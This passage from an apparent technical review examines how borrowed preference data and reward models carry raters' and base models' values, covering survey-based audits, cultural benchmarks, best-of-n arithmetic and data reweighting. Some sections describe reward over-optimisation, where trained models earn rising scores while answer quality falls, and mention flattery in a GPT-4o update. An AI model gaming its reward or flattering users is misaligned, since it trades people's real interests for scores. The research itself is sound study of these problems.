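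The researchers adjusted their ranking by reversing a vote whenever the same clinician had given the losing answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. This changed at most about 6% of the comparisons but noticeably altered the order of the models. The models had answered different mixes of cases, so neither ranking reliably shows which model is safest. Unlike the Arena repair, the adjustment used the raters' own judgements to identify which votes to change. This was possible only because the clinicians had scored safety separately when they voted. HH-RLHF and the Arena votes have no such scores.

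## Whose values do ready-made reward models reward?

A developer who downloads a finished reward model often can't see the comparisons behind it, and so can't correct individual votes. But anyone can give the model a prompt with several answers and see which one it scores highest. Researchers have audited open reward models this way, and some of the values they found came from the base model rather than the raters.

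### Comparing scores with opinion surveys

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center. One question asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. Each reward model saw a question, its list of options and one of those options as the answer, and gave that answer a score. After scoring every option, Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 1:

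share of option c = e^(r(c)) / (sum of e^(r) over all options)

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Elle then compared the shares with the proportions of people who chose each option, both overall and within 60 demographic groups:

match = average over all questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

For ordered options, such as "definitely" to "definitely not", the distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many people would have to change their answer, and by how many steps, to turn one set of shares into the other. For unordered options, as in the questions Elle made from PRISM, it is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each set of shares with the average of the two. A match of 1 means the shares are identical.

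On PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.930 for a 7-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project to 0.732 for Beaver, from the PKU-Alignment project. The match varied more between reward models than between demographic groups.

These figures are hard to interpret because they depend on how far apart a model's scores are, as well as on which options it favours. Suppose 40% of people choose the first of four ordered options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. Three reward models might compare with them as follows:

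| Scores for the four options | Resulting shares (rounded) | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, −1 | 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% | 0.84 |
| 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 46%, 28%, 17%, 10% | 0.97 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25% each | 0.83 |

The first two models rank the options identically and would select the same answer in best-of-n, yet their matches differ by 0.13. The third favors no option, but its match is almost as high as the first model's. A high match therefore doesn't show that a reward model reflects people's views.

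Elle puts more weight on which groups each model matched best, and the models were more alike on this measure. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means they ranked the groups in the same order and 0 means their orders were unrelated. The models agreed most on the order of income groups (0.91) and least on citizenship (0.05). On PRISM, the correlations for individual attributes were lower, from 0.08 to 0.66. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They did worse with some religious groups and with people at the political extremes.

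Part of this shared order may come from the method. A reward model that spreads its shares evenly will match a divided group better than a united one, so people at the extremes could get a low match simply because they agree with one another. Three of the seven models also come from the OpenAssistant project, which would make them more alike. But *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a separate audit, also found significant differences in how well reward models agreed with different user groups, which it compared across nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity.

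Elle tested whether telling a reward model whose view to take would improve a poor match. Elle tried three methods: adding a short description of the person, telling the model to answer as a member of the group, and adding a survey question about the person's identity with its answer. The effects were small, and most of the models matched the target group better without any of these additions. This may be because ordinary preference data rarely records who the rater was, so a reward model has little chance to learn what a description of a person implies about their preferences.

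Elle also tested for stereotypes, and the results depended on the test. UltraRM was among the most accurate models on BBQ, a set of questions such as which of two men planted a bomb, where the right answer is sometimes that nobody can tell. But on StereoSet, where the choices are a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype and an irrelevant one, UltraRM consistently favoured the stereotype, which a developer who ran only BBQ would have missed.

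### Do survey scores predict behaviour in chat?

Few users ask a chatbot to choose from a list of survey options. A reward model is trained mostly on full replies, so a phrase such as "A very good thing" is an unusual answer for it, and the score may reflect the phrase's tone as much as the opinion it expresses. Elle found no significant effect of the prompt's wording and layout on the ranking of the options, but checked this on only one question.

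The five-country survey also suggests that people's stated values have little effect on which answers they choose for everyday requests. Similarly, the opinions a reward model favors on immigration or religion may have little effect on how it scores advice about a wedding toast. Those opinions matter more when a user asks for an opinion or when the answer depends on one.

The direct test would be to train chat models with these reward models and compare the chat models' answers, which Elle leaves for future work. Some evidence of this kind exists for image generators. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that image reward models' scores varied with the race and gender of the people shown, and that optimising against these models changed who appeared in the images.

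The seven models are also old and small. Most date from 2023, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. Elle ran the tests between March and November 2024. Newer reward models might favour different groups, so a developer should repeat the audit on the model it plans to use instead of relying on these rankings.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A survey can measure a reward model's preferences only on the questions and options it includes. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Gemma about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. Because this method tests every token, it can't miss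 the highest- or lowest-scoring single-token answer to the question.

The researchers compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between more than 7,000 items. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the correlation averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the site's users, and 0.55 between two reward models. The models' rankings were therefore more similar to one another than to these users' rankings, but still differed considerably.

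One of the largest disagreements concerned "Black people", which the site's users ranked about 200th and the reward models ranked 6,591st on average. In the one-word test, "blacks" and "homosexuals" were among the lowest-scoring answers for two of the models. Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness data causes this, because these groups appear there mostly in rejected or unsafe examples. That fits the finding that models trained on HH-RLHF refused safe requests more often when the requests mentioned certain groups. However, poor records of the training data make the cause hard to confirm.

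The EloEverything users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models didn't. The name of a group is also a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. A one-word test can't show whether a useful reply loses points for mentioning a group, which is what matters for a product.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

One developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". Since the data was the same, the difference probably came from the base models.

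Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this explanation using a dictionary that psychologists built to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and recorded how ten reward models ranked the words.

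For the best thing, the six Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium effect. In both families, though, communion words outnumbered agency words among a model's ten highest-scoring words, on average. A Gemma model's top ten had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama model's had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

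The same pattern appeared in the language models before anyone turned them into reward models. Llama was more likely than Gemma to answer with agency words, both in the chat versions and in the versions trained only to continue text. To compare the two families across a whole vocabulary, the researchers used the implicit reward from DPO. They treated Llama as if it were a version of Gemma that someone had trained on preferences, and calculated which answers that imaginary training must have rewarded:

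implicit reward of a word = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives the word as its answer, and q is the probability that Llama does. The first factor keeps out words that neither model would ever write, since a change from one in a trillion to one in a billion would otherwise look enormous. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama chat model with a Gemma one, and the gap generally grew with model size.

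### How much preference data removes the difference?

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. The choice of dataset made little difference, but more data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two models close together.

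A reward model built on Qwen was harder to change. It favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two didn't narrow during training on Skywork. The gap remained after 106,000 comparisons from the second dataset.

These amounts are large compared with the roughly 10,000 comparisons that are often enough to do well on RewardBench. A developer who pays for 10,000 comparisons from local users could therefore get a reward model that scores well on the benchmark but whose values still come largely from the base model. PRISM, with about 27,000 comparisons, is also well below the amount that made the Llama and Gemma reward models converge.

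One reason may be that the answers in most comparisons don't differ on these values, so the reward model keeps whatever tendency it started with. A smaller set of comparisons whose answers do differ on these values might work better than 100,000 general ones, but the experiment did not test this.

The training method probably matters too. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so training all the weights might remove more of the difference. The pair that first ranked "Love" and "Freedom" highest still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Its developer used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values. Representation anchoring, which improves accuracy on new datasets, might also leave more of the base model's values in place.

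The training runs started from chat versions that Meta and Google had already tuned, partly on other people's preferences, so those values don't come only from the text the base models learned from. The base models, which were trained only to continue text, show the same pattern, so the tuning can't fully explain it, but it may have strengthened the difference.

The evidence comes from one-word answers and covers two dimensions of value in detail, and the researchers didn't train chat models to see how far the difference carries over to them. But the controlled runs show that the same dataset can produce reward models with different values when developers use different base models. Studying a dataset's raters and labels is therefore not enough to predict what a reward model trained on it will favour. Developers have tended to choose base models for performance, and research has helped them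 do so. For example, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) showed that combining results from a few benchmarks helps developers choose a base model.

### Preferences stated in the prompt

A single reward model may be able to serve people with different tastes if they say what they want. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *RMGAP* with 1,097 sets, each containing four answers to the same basic request. The answers in a set differ in style along five scales: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each scale has five levels, and any two answers in a set had to be at least eight steps apart in total across the scales. For mathematics and code, they checked that the answers were correct, so that style would decide which one was best.

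They specified the preference by rewriting the request. A language model read all four answers and wrote a separate prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer would be the right choice. In one set of answers defining armed robbery, the prompt for a short, highly formal answer asks for a precise legal definition, while the prompt for a long, casual one asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases to test whether a reward model's ranking depends on the exact wording.

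Under this design, a reward model with one fixed set of preferences would rank the four answers in the same order for every prompt. It would be right in exactly half of the pairwise comparisons and would pick the intended answer for one prompt in four, which is no better than guessing.

The table shows some of the 24 reward models and scoring set-ups that Zhou and Li tested. The last column gives the share of cases in which all three wordings of a prompt produced the same ranking.

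| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3 235B, asked to rank the answers | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen3 235B, asked to score each answer separately | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |

The two most accurate models are almost tied. Both clearly respond to the stated preference, but they miss the intended answer about half the time. When the large Qwen model ranks the answers together, it is accurate but unstable, so a user who rephrased a request could easily get a different answer. Scoring each answer separately makes its rankings more stable but much less accurate. A Tulu 3 model trained with DPO and used as a reward model reached only 55.38% pairwise accuracy, little better than a model with fixed preferences. An ordinary reward model built on the same base reached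 62.68% and was more consistent across wordings.

Elle had less success than Zhou and Li at steering reward models, but Elle's task was harder. A request to explain a crime to teenagers describes the answer the user wants. Stating that the user is a woman or a Southerner leaves the reward model to predict what people in that group prefer, and many of them disagree with each other. Zhou and Li also tested mostly newer models.

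The scores may understate what reward models can do, because language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people might not always agree that the intended answer is best. But the test is also easier than real use in one way, because many users never say how formal or technical they want a reply to be. The test is entirely in English, and because it covers only style, it can't show whether a reward model would follow a stated religious or political preference. Zhou and Li did not check whether better scores lead to better chat models.

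### Tests of cultural awareness

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model recognises an answer that suits the local culture. Translated benchmarks such as M-RewardBench can't show this. CARB covers ten cultures, each with its own language, and has 8,576 prompts about local knowledge, values, safety and idioms. For each prompt, the reward model has to pick the best of four answers.

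The researchers had a strong model write the correct answer from reference material about the right culture, and had models write the three wrong answers from material that didn't match that culture. Human annotators checked 200 sets for each culture and agreed with one another more than 80% of the time.

The best model, the same large Qwen model that did well on RMGAP, averaged 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best model that outputs a score, a Skywork model built on Gemma, averaged 73.0%. The leading models did well on safety and worst on values, where their results also varied most between cultures. English wasn't always the easiest language; the Qwen model scored 71.5% in English and 83.4% in German.

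CARB measures something that M-RewardBench, a translated benchmark, misses. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 80.3% and RRM-7B, a smaller judging model, scored 79.9%. On the same languages in CARB, GPT-4o scored 72.3% and RRM-7B scored 40.9%.

The CARB researchers also checked whether a reward model's score predicts the behaviour of chat models trained with it, which the survey audits did not do. They trained the same chat model with each of 17 reward models and tested the resulting models on other cultural benchmarks. CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the test results, and M-RewardBench scores for less than 10%. The comparison favours CARB somewhat, because the final tests also measured cultural knowledge and GPT-4o judged most of them. But it shows that an audit can predict how a chat model will behave on the kind of task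 the audit tests.

A reward model may choose correctly on CARB for superficial reasons. The researchers took answers in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and changed either the central cultural fact or something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording, the language or an explicit mention of the culture. The best reward models reacted most to the changed fact, while weaker ones reacted more to the superficial changes. Training a model to write out cultural criteria before judging reduced this reliance on superficial features.

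CARB also treats each culture as having one best answer. This is reasonable for a question about a local holiday or the meaning of an idiom, but harder to defend for the prompts about values, which come from the World Values Survey, because people within a country disagree about them. A low score is a good reason to reject a reward model for a product in that country, but a high score shows only that the model can recognise what CARB counts as typical there. A developer still has to ask local users which answers they would choose.

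## What happens when a model is optimised against a borrowed reward?

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks typical answers, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning search for the answers with the highest scores. If the source raters liked a trait that the target users dislike, the highest-scoring answers tend to have a lot of it. This disagreement can therefore affect most of what the trained model writes, even if it decides only a minority of ordinary comparisons.

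### An illustration with two traits

Suppose each answer has two traits. Everyone values the first, q, which might be accuracy. The source raters like the second, f, which might be flattery, but the target users mildly dislike it:

source reward = q + f

value to target users = q − 0.5f

Among the answers a chat model writes, q and f are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are invented. The correlation between the two formulas is:

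r = 0.5 / (√2 × √1.25) = 0.32

For normally distributed traits, the share of pairs that two rewards rank the same way is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which here is 60%.

Now suppose the chat model writes 16 answers and we keep the one with the highest source reward. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer scores 1.766 × √2 = 2.50. Half of that comes from q and half from f. The target users gain 1.25 from the extra q and lose half as much from the extra f, which leaves them 0.62 better off than with a random answer. Selecting with their own reward would have gained them 1.766 × √1.25 = 1.97.

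| Answers to choose from | Score from the source reward | Gain for target users | Gain with their own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.36 | 1.15 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 0.62 | 1.97 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 0.83 | 2.62 |

Optimising against the borrowed reward gives the target users 32% of the achievable gain in every row, which equals the correlation, r. This is because an answer k standard deviations above average on the source reward is, on average, r × k standard deviations above average for the target users, whatever k is. The share is the same for reinforcement learning, as long as the two trained models have moved equally far from the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the gain that users miss grows with optimisation, from 0.79 with four answers to 1.79 with 64.

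If the target users disliked f more strongly and valued answers at q − 1.5f, they would still agree with the source reward on 44% of pairs, but best-of-16 would give them answers worth 0.62 less to them than a random answer. Choosing from more than 16 answers would increase the loss.

The formula can also be inverted to give r = sin(π × (agreement − 1/2)). At 75% agreement, optimising against the borrowed reward produces 71% of the achievable gain, and at 70% it produces 59%. This five-point drop in agreement, close to the average gap of 5.22 points that Le and colleagues found between datasets, therefore reduces the gain by about a sixth.

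Measured accuracy differs from true agreement because real labels contain mistakes. If a fifth of the labels were randomly reversed, measured accuracies of 75% and 70% would correspond to true agreement of 92% and 83%. The share of the gain would then fall from 97% to 87%, a slightly smaller loss from a much higher starting point than if measured accuracy were treated as agreement.

The other assumptions are harder to correct for. Some traits, such as refusing a request, are either present or absent, so a normal distribution describes them badly. People may also enjoy a little of something but dislike a lot of it, as with the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The illustration is most useful for moderate optimisation, where the chosen answers still resemble those the raters saw.

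### When further training makes the answers worse

In the illustration, more optimisation always helps the target users a little as long as r is positive. In real training, more optimisation can lower the quality of the answers while the reward model's scores keep rising, a problem known as over-optimisation. The highest-scoring answers are often unusual ones that the reward model has overrated.

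An experiment in story writing shows how large the reversal can be. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) began with 21,000 pairs of stories that people posted on Reddit, using votes to decide which story in each pair was better. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these pairs as a reference judge, and its choices matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. They trained smaller judges using the reference judge's verdicts on other human-written stories, and then used the smaller judges to train story-writing models, with the judge choosing between two new stories at each step.

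One of the small judges had 4 billion parameters and wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. The reference judge's rating of the writer trained with this small judge rose to 803 Elo points, then fell to 501 by step 460. A writer trained with an ordinary Qwen model of the same size as the judge, which had not been trained on the Reddit stories, finished at 542. The specialised judge was the better choice only for a short training run.

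The small judges were trained on stories written by people but had to judge stories written by a model, a mismatch that often occurs when a developer reuses old comparisons. The reference judge had the same problem, and nobody checked its verdicts on the new stories against human readers, so some of the fall could be due to its errors.

Best-of-n can also over-optimise a reward model, so that choosing from more answers gives worse results. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), reward models chose from up to 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions. Over-optimisation occurred with many of the reward models on a set of programming problems. A larger choice of answers is more likely to include a correct one, but also a wrong one that the reward model overrates.

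Optimising a model against a borrowed reward doesn't always lead to over-optimisation. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small Qwen model for 100 steps using a judge whose scores are meant to equal the probability that an answer is correct. It then compared the judge's scores with the answer key for all 25,600 answers the model wrote during training. The average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true share of correct answers throughout, so there was no sign that the model had learned to earn undeserved reward.

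This is encouraging evidence that a judge can handle answers unlike those it has seen before, at least in a short run. It is weaker evidence about borrowed preferences, because a correct answer to a mathematics problem is correct for everyone, whereas people differ in which answers they prefer. A judge could predict the source raters' choices perfectly and still reward the wrong answers when used to train a model for other people.

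### Does a more accurate reward model train a better chat model?

Training a chat model with every available reward model is expensive, so developers usually compare reward models on a benchmark and pick a high scorer. Frick and colleagues tested how well this works. They chose nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench and had each rate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They then used the ratings to train nine copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model with DPO, and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

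The original Llama model was rated 1178. The best of the nine copies reached 1216, but four scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the original. The lowest-rated copy was trained against a reward model with 340 billion parameters, and the second-best against one with 8 billion. Among these nine, copies trained against reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to get lower ratings from the public.

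The best predictor of the final ratings was how accurately a reward model predicted earlier votes on Chatbot Arena (correlation 0.77). Those votes came from the same site as the final ones, and so from similar people. The correlation is imprecise because it is based on only nine reward models, but it supports testing a borrowed reward model on comparisons from the people who will use the product. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories, such as mathematics or difficult prompts, also predicted the final ratings better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a chat model can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

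Later benchmarks predict some uses of a reward model much better than others. *RewardBench 2* is very informative about best-of-n sampling. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from a Tulu 3 model, and the correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87.

Reinforcement learning was different. The researchers trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, all of which they had trained themselves. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. The table shows five of the 17 runs. The best-of-16 column and the last column use different sets of tests, so their figures can't be compared.

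| Reward model built on | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 chat model | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 chat model | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

When reward models were built on Tulu and trained on Tulu's data, raising their benchmark score above about 50 did not improve the chat model, whose score stayed at around 60. Very poor reward models did harm the chat model, and one that scored 6.1 lowered its score to 38.0.

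The reward model with the highest benchmark score in the experiment was also the best at choosing from 16 answers, yet training against it barely improved the chat model. This reward model was built on Meta's Llama chat model instead of Tulu. The mismatch was not large, because both descend from the same Llama base model. A weaker Kullback–Leibler penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues don't establish why a shared lineage matters so much.

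The prompts also mattered. Some reward models were trained only on the Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those used in the reinforcement learning, and the two chat models trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5. There were few runs, and the tests measured general skills, not whether the answers suited a particular group. But the results show that a generally good reward model can be bad for a particular chat model.

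Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. This supports reusing the comparisons to train a new reward model from a close relative of the chat model. The new reward model would probably also inherit some of that relative's values, as the experiments with "Love" and "Freedom" suggest.

Other research has also found that reward models that judge well do not always give the best training results. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), conventionally trained reward models did well on preference tests but gave substantially worse results in reinforcement learning than models with an extra stage of pretraining. Raychev and colleagues found that small judge models that reasoned before each verdict were more accurate, at every size, than those that answered directly. But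 in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the judges that answered directly produced the better writing model.

That result has several possible explanations. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The reference judge that rated the writers also answered directly, and it may have shared some preferences with the small judges that did the same. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

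### Why some errors do more damage than others

Part of the reason accuracy predicts so poorly is that it counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out mathematically which errors affect reinforcement learning. In the simplest case they analyse, the rate at which training strengthens the tendency to write an answer y is:

π(y) × (reward of y − average reward)

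Here π(y) is the probability that the model currently writes y. An error in the reward for an answer the model almost never writes has little effect, because π(y) is close to zero. An error in the reward for an answer that scores below average also usually does little harm, because training already pushes the model away from that answer.

Some reward errors even help, because training on the true rewards can keep a model at mediocre answers. Suppose a model writes a poor answer (true reward 0) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 50% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 for the excellent one, so training initially strengthens the mediocre answer about 16 times as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that a model can get stuck around mediocre answers in this way for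 an arbitrarily long time.

If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average reward falls to 0.01 and only the excellent answer has a positive rate. This error makes the reward model less accurate but more effective for training.

The damage from a borrowed reward therefore depends on what the chat model tends to write. If the chat model almost never offers religious comfort to the grieving user who wants it, a reward model that scores such answers too low will change little. A reward model that scores them correctly will also change little, because training has almost no such answers to strengthen. Replacing the reward model would not be enough without also getting the chat model to write them.

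Shang and colleagues used the theory to design versions of ranking accuracy that give harmful errors more weight. Across several datasets and model families, these versions usually predicted the trained model's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak. The theory assumes a much simpler model than a real chat model, with a single prompt and exact calculations of how to improve it.

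### A bias that the chat model did not learn

Errors also may not matter if the training prompts never touch on them. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which has the best flag. They had the Starling reward model, which was trained on GPT-4's judgements, score 181 countries as answers to each question. Its ranking correlated with the opinions of American adults in Gallup polls at 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023.

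The chat model trained with this reward model produced a ranking of countries that had little in common with the reward model's and stayed close to those of other models built on the same Mistral base model. Ryan and colleagues infer that the reward had no influence on the ranking because questions like these did not come up in training.

The researchers tested only one reward model and one chat model, and they measured the chat model's opinions by the probability it assigned to each sentence, not by the answers it wrote. Still, the result is a useful warning about audits of reward models. A bias in the scores shows what a chat model could learn, but whether the model learns it depends on the prompts and answers used in training.

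### What changed between base model and chat model

Ryan and colleagues also tracked four chat models from base model to final version, testing the intermediate versions that were public. Two of them, Tulu 2 and Zephyr, were trained on GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback.

The test of English dialects used transcripts of a game in which one person gives hints and another guesses a secret word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian. The language model read each transcript up to the correct guess and had to name the word. The base models did about equally badly for all three groups, with accuracy of roughly 5% for Llama and 8% for Mistral.

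Training helped every group but helped Americans most. Fine-tuning Mistral on example answers, which produced the model Zephyr is built on, raised accuracy by 29.3 points on American transcripts, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Nearly all of this change came from training on example answers. The later preference training changed much less, although it significantly improved Zephyr's results for Americans alone.

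The example answers also explain much of what happened in other languages. Tulu 2's developers meant to build an English assistant, but 13.1% of its example data was in other languages, and the model's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. Zephyr, whose example data was 99.9% English, got worse in six of the nine languages on a second test, which required finding answers in a passage.

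The finished models' opinions moved towards American ones on 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Llama 2's base model matched Nigerian opinion 2.5 points better than American opinion, while its chat version matched American opinion 3.5 points better than Nigerian. Its tilt towards American over Jordanian opinion grew from 0.3 points to 4.5. There was no significant shift relative to German or Australian opinion.

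Meta never released the version of Llama 2 from before preference training, so outsiders can't tell which stage caused the American shift. The dialect results suggest that the example answers are at least as suspect as the comparisons people made for Meta. A developer who replaces a borrowed preference dataset but keeps borrowed example answers may leave the larger problem in place.

### Training on different groups' ratings

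In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues varied the raters and kept the prompts and answers the same. A model with no safety training answered prompts about gender, and 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated the answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. They repeated this with seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

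| Ratings compared | Quality measured | Difference in the trained models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +4.9 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +4.6 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −3.5 |

All three differences are statistically significant, so the raters' identity affected the models, but the differences are small. Training on everyone's ratings cut toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no training, about seven times the difference between using women's ratings and men's. The effects also did not spread to other traits. For example, the models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

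A higher score for emotional awareness doesn't mean that a model suits more people. Black and conservative participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than white and liberal participants had, so the groups evidently applied different standards. GPT-4o-mini then scored every model by a single standard. Ali and colleagues report that its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but not whether Black or conservative users would have preferred the models trained on their own group's ratings, which is the comparison a developer most needs.

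The study may also overstate what would happen with ordinary preference data, because participants rated answers one at a time. A group's general strictness affects such ratings but not direct choices between two answers. But the study covered only two wealthy countries and did not train separate American and German models, so larger differences could exist between populations that are further apart.

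In this experiment, how the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every individual rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 when they kept only the majority's view of each answer. That 8.4-point difference is more than twice the gap between using women's ratings and using men's. Having less data after a majority vote doesn't fully explain it, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per answer and cut toxicity by 22.9 points.

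## Can borrowed data be adapted cheaply to a new group or product?

Several methods let a developer keep a borrowed dataset that rewards the wrong things and use a smaller amount of new data to change what a reward model learns from it. These methods have had the best results when adapting data to a different kind of task. The evidence that they can adapt it to people with different tastes is much weaker, and some of the early successes came from simulated users or a software error.

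### Giving old comparisons new weights

In ordinary training, every comparison counts equally. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give each one its own weight, so that comparisons that help with the target count for more:

weighted loss = w₁ × (loss on comparison 1) + w₂ × (loss on comparison 2) + …

They then look for the non-negative weights that minimise the finished model's target loss, which is its average loss on a separate set of comparisons from the target. They use this set only to choose the weights, not to train the reward model.

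To find the weights, the researchers differentiate through the training process. They calculate how the target loss would change if one comparison had counted slightly more. For a single training step of size α, the answer is:

change in target loss per unit of wᵢ = −α × (gradient of target loss · gradient of loss on comparison i)

A gradient is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises a loss fastest. If the gradients for comparison i and the target point the same way, learning from the comparison also helps with the target, so the comparison's weight rises. If they point in opposite directions, its weight falls, sometimes to zero. Driss and colleagues make this calculation over stretches of training, typically 5–10% of a run, because looking only one step ahead gave worse results.

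In their main test, they adapted 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena to questions about science, mathematics and coding. They used 6,796 comparisons on these subjects to set the weights and another 6,796 to test the result. Qualified annotators had labelled some of these comparisons, and the others were labelled by mathematical correctness. Reweighting gave a test loss of 0.578, 15% lower than with equal weights. The best method that only kept or discarded comparisons had a loss of 0.619.

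The unweighted model's loss was about 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 it would get by scoring both answers equally, so its predictions were barely more useful than guesses. Reweighting raised the typical probability it gave to the preferred answer from about 51% to 56% (e^(−0.68) and e^(−0.578)). The improvement is real, but the reweighted model is still a weak reward model, partly because it has only 0.5 billion parameters.

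Keeping only the 10% of old comparisons that the selection methods rated most useful did much more harm than good, raising the loss above 1. In one method's selection, the preferred answer was the shorter one in 81% of pairs, compared with 40% in the full dataset, so the reward model may have learned to reward brevity.

### How many target comparisons does reweighting need?

A developer with 6,796 comparisons from the target could also just train on them. Driss and colleagues tested this with about 33,000 Arena votes and four budgets of target comparisons, from about 1,700 to the full 6,796. At every budget, the best approach was to use 250 comparisons to set the weights and add the rest to the training data. Using all of them for either purpose alone did worse, so reweighting is a useful supplement to new training data but not a substitute for it.

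A set of 250 can be enough because it only has to show which old comparisons are relevant, rather than teach the model the target's preferences from scratch. But the weights can fit the target set too closely. In a test with 3,000 comparisons on expert-level prompts, the first few updates to the weights improved results on new comparisons, and later updates made them worse. The researchers set aside another 100 comparisons to decide when to stop training.

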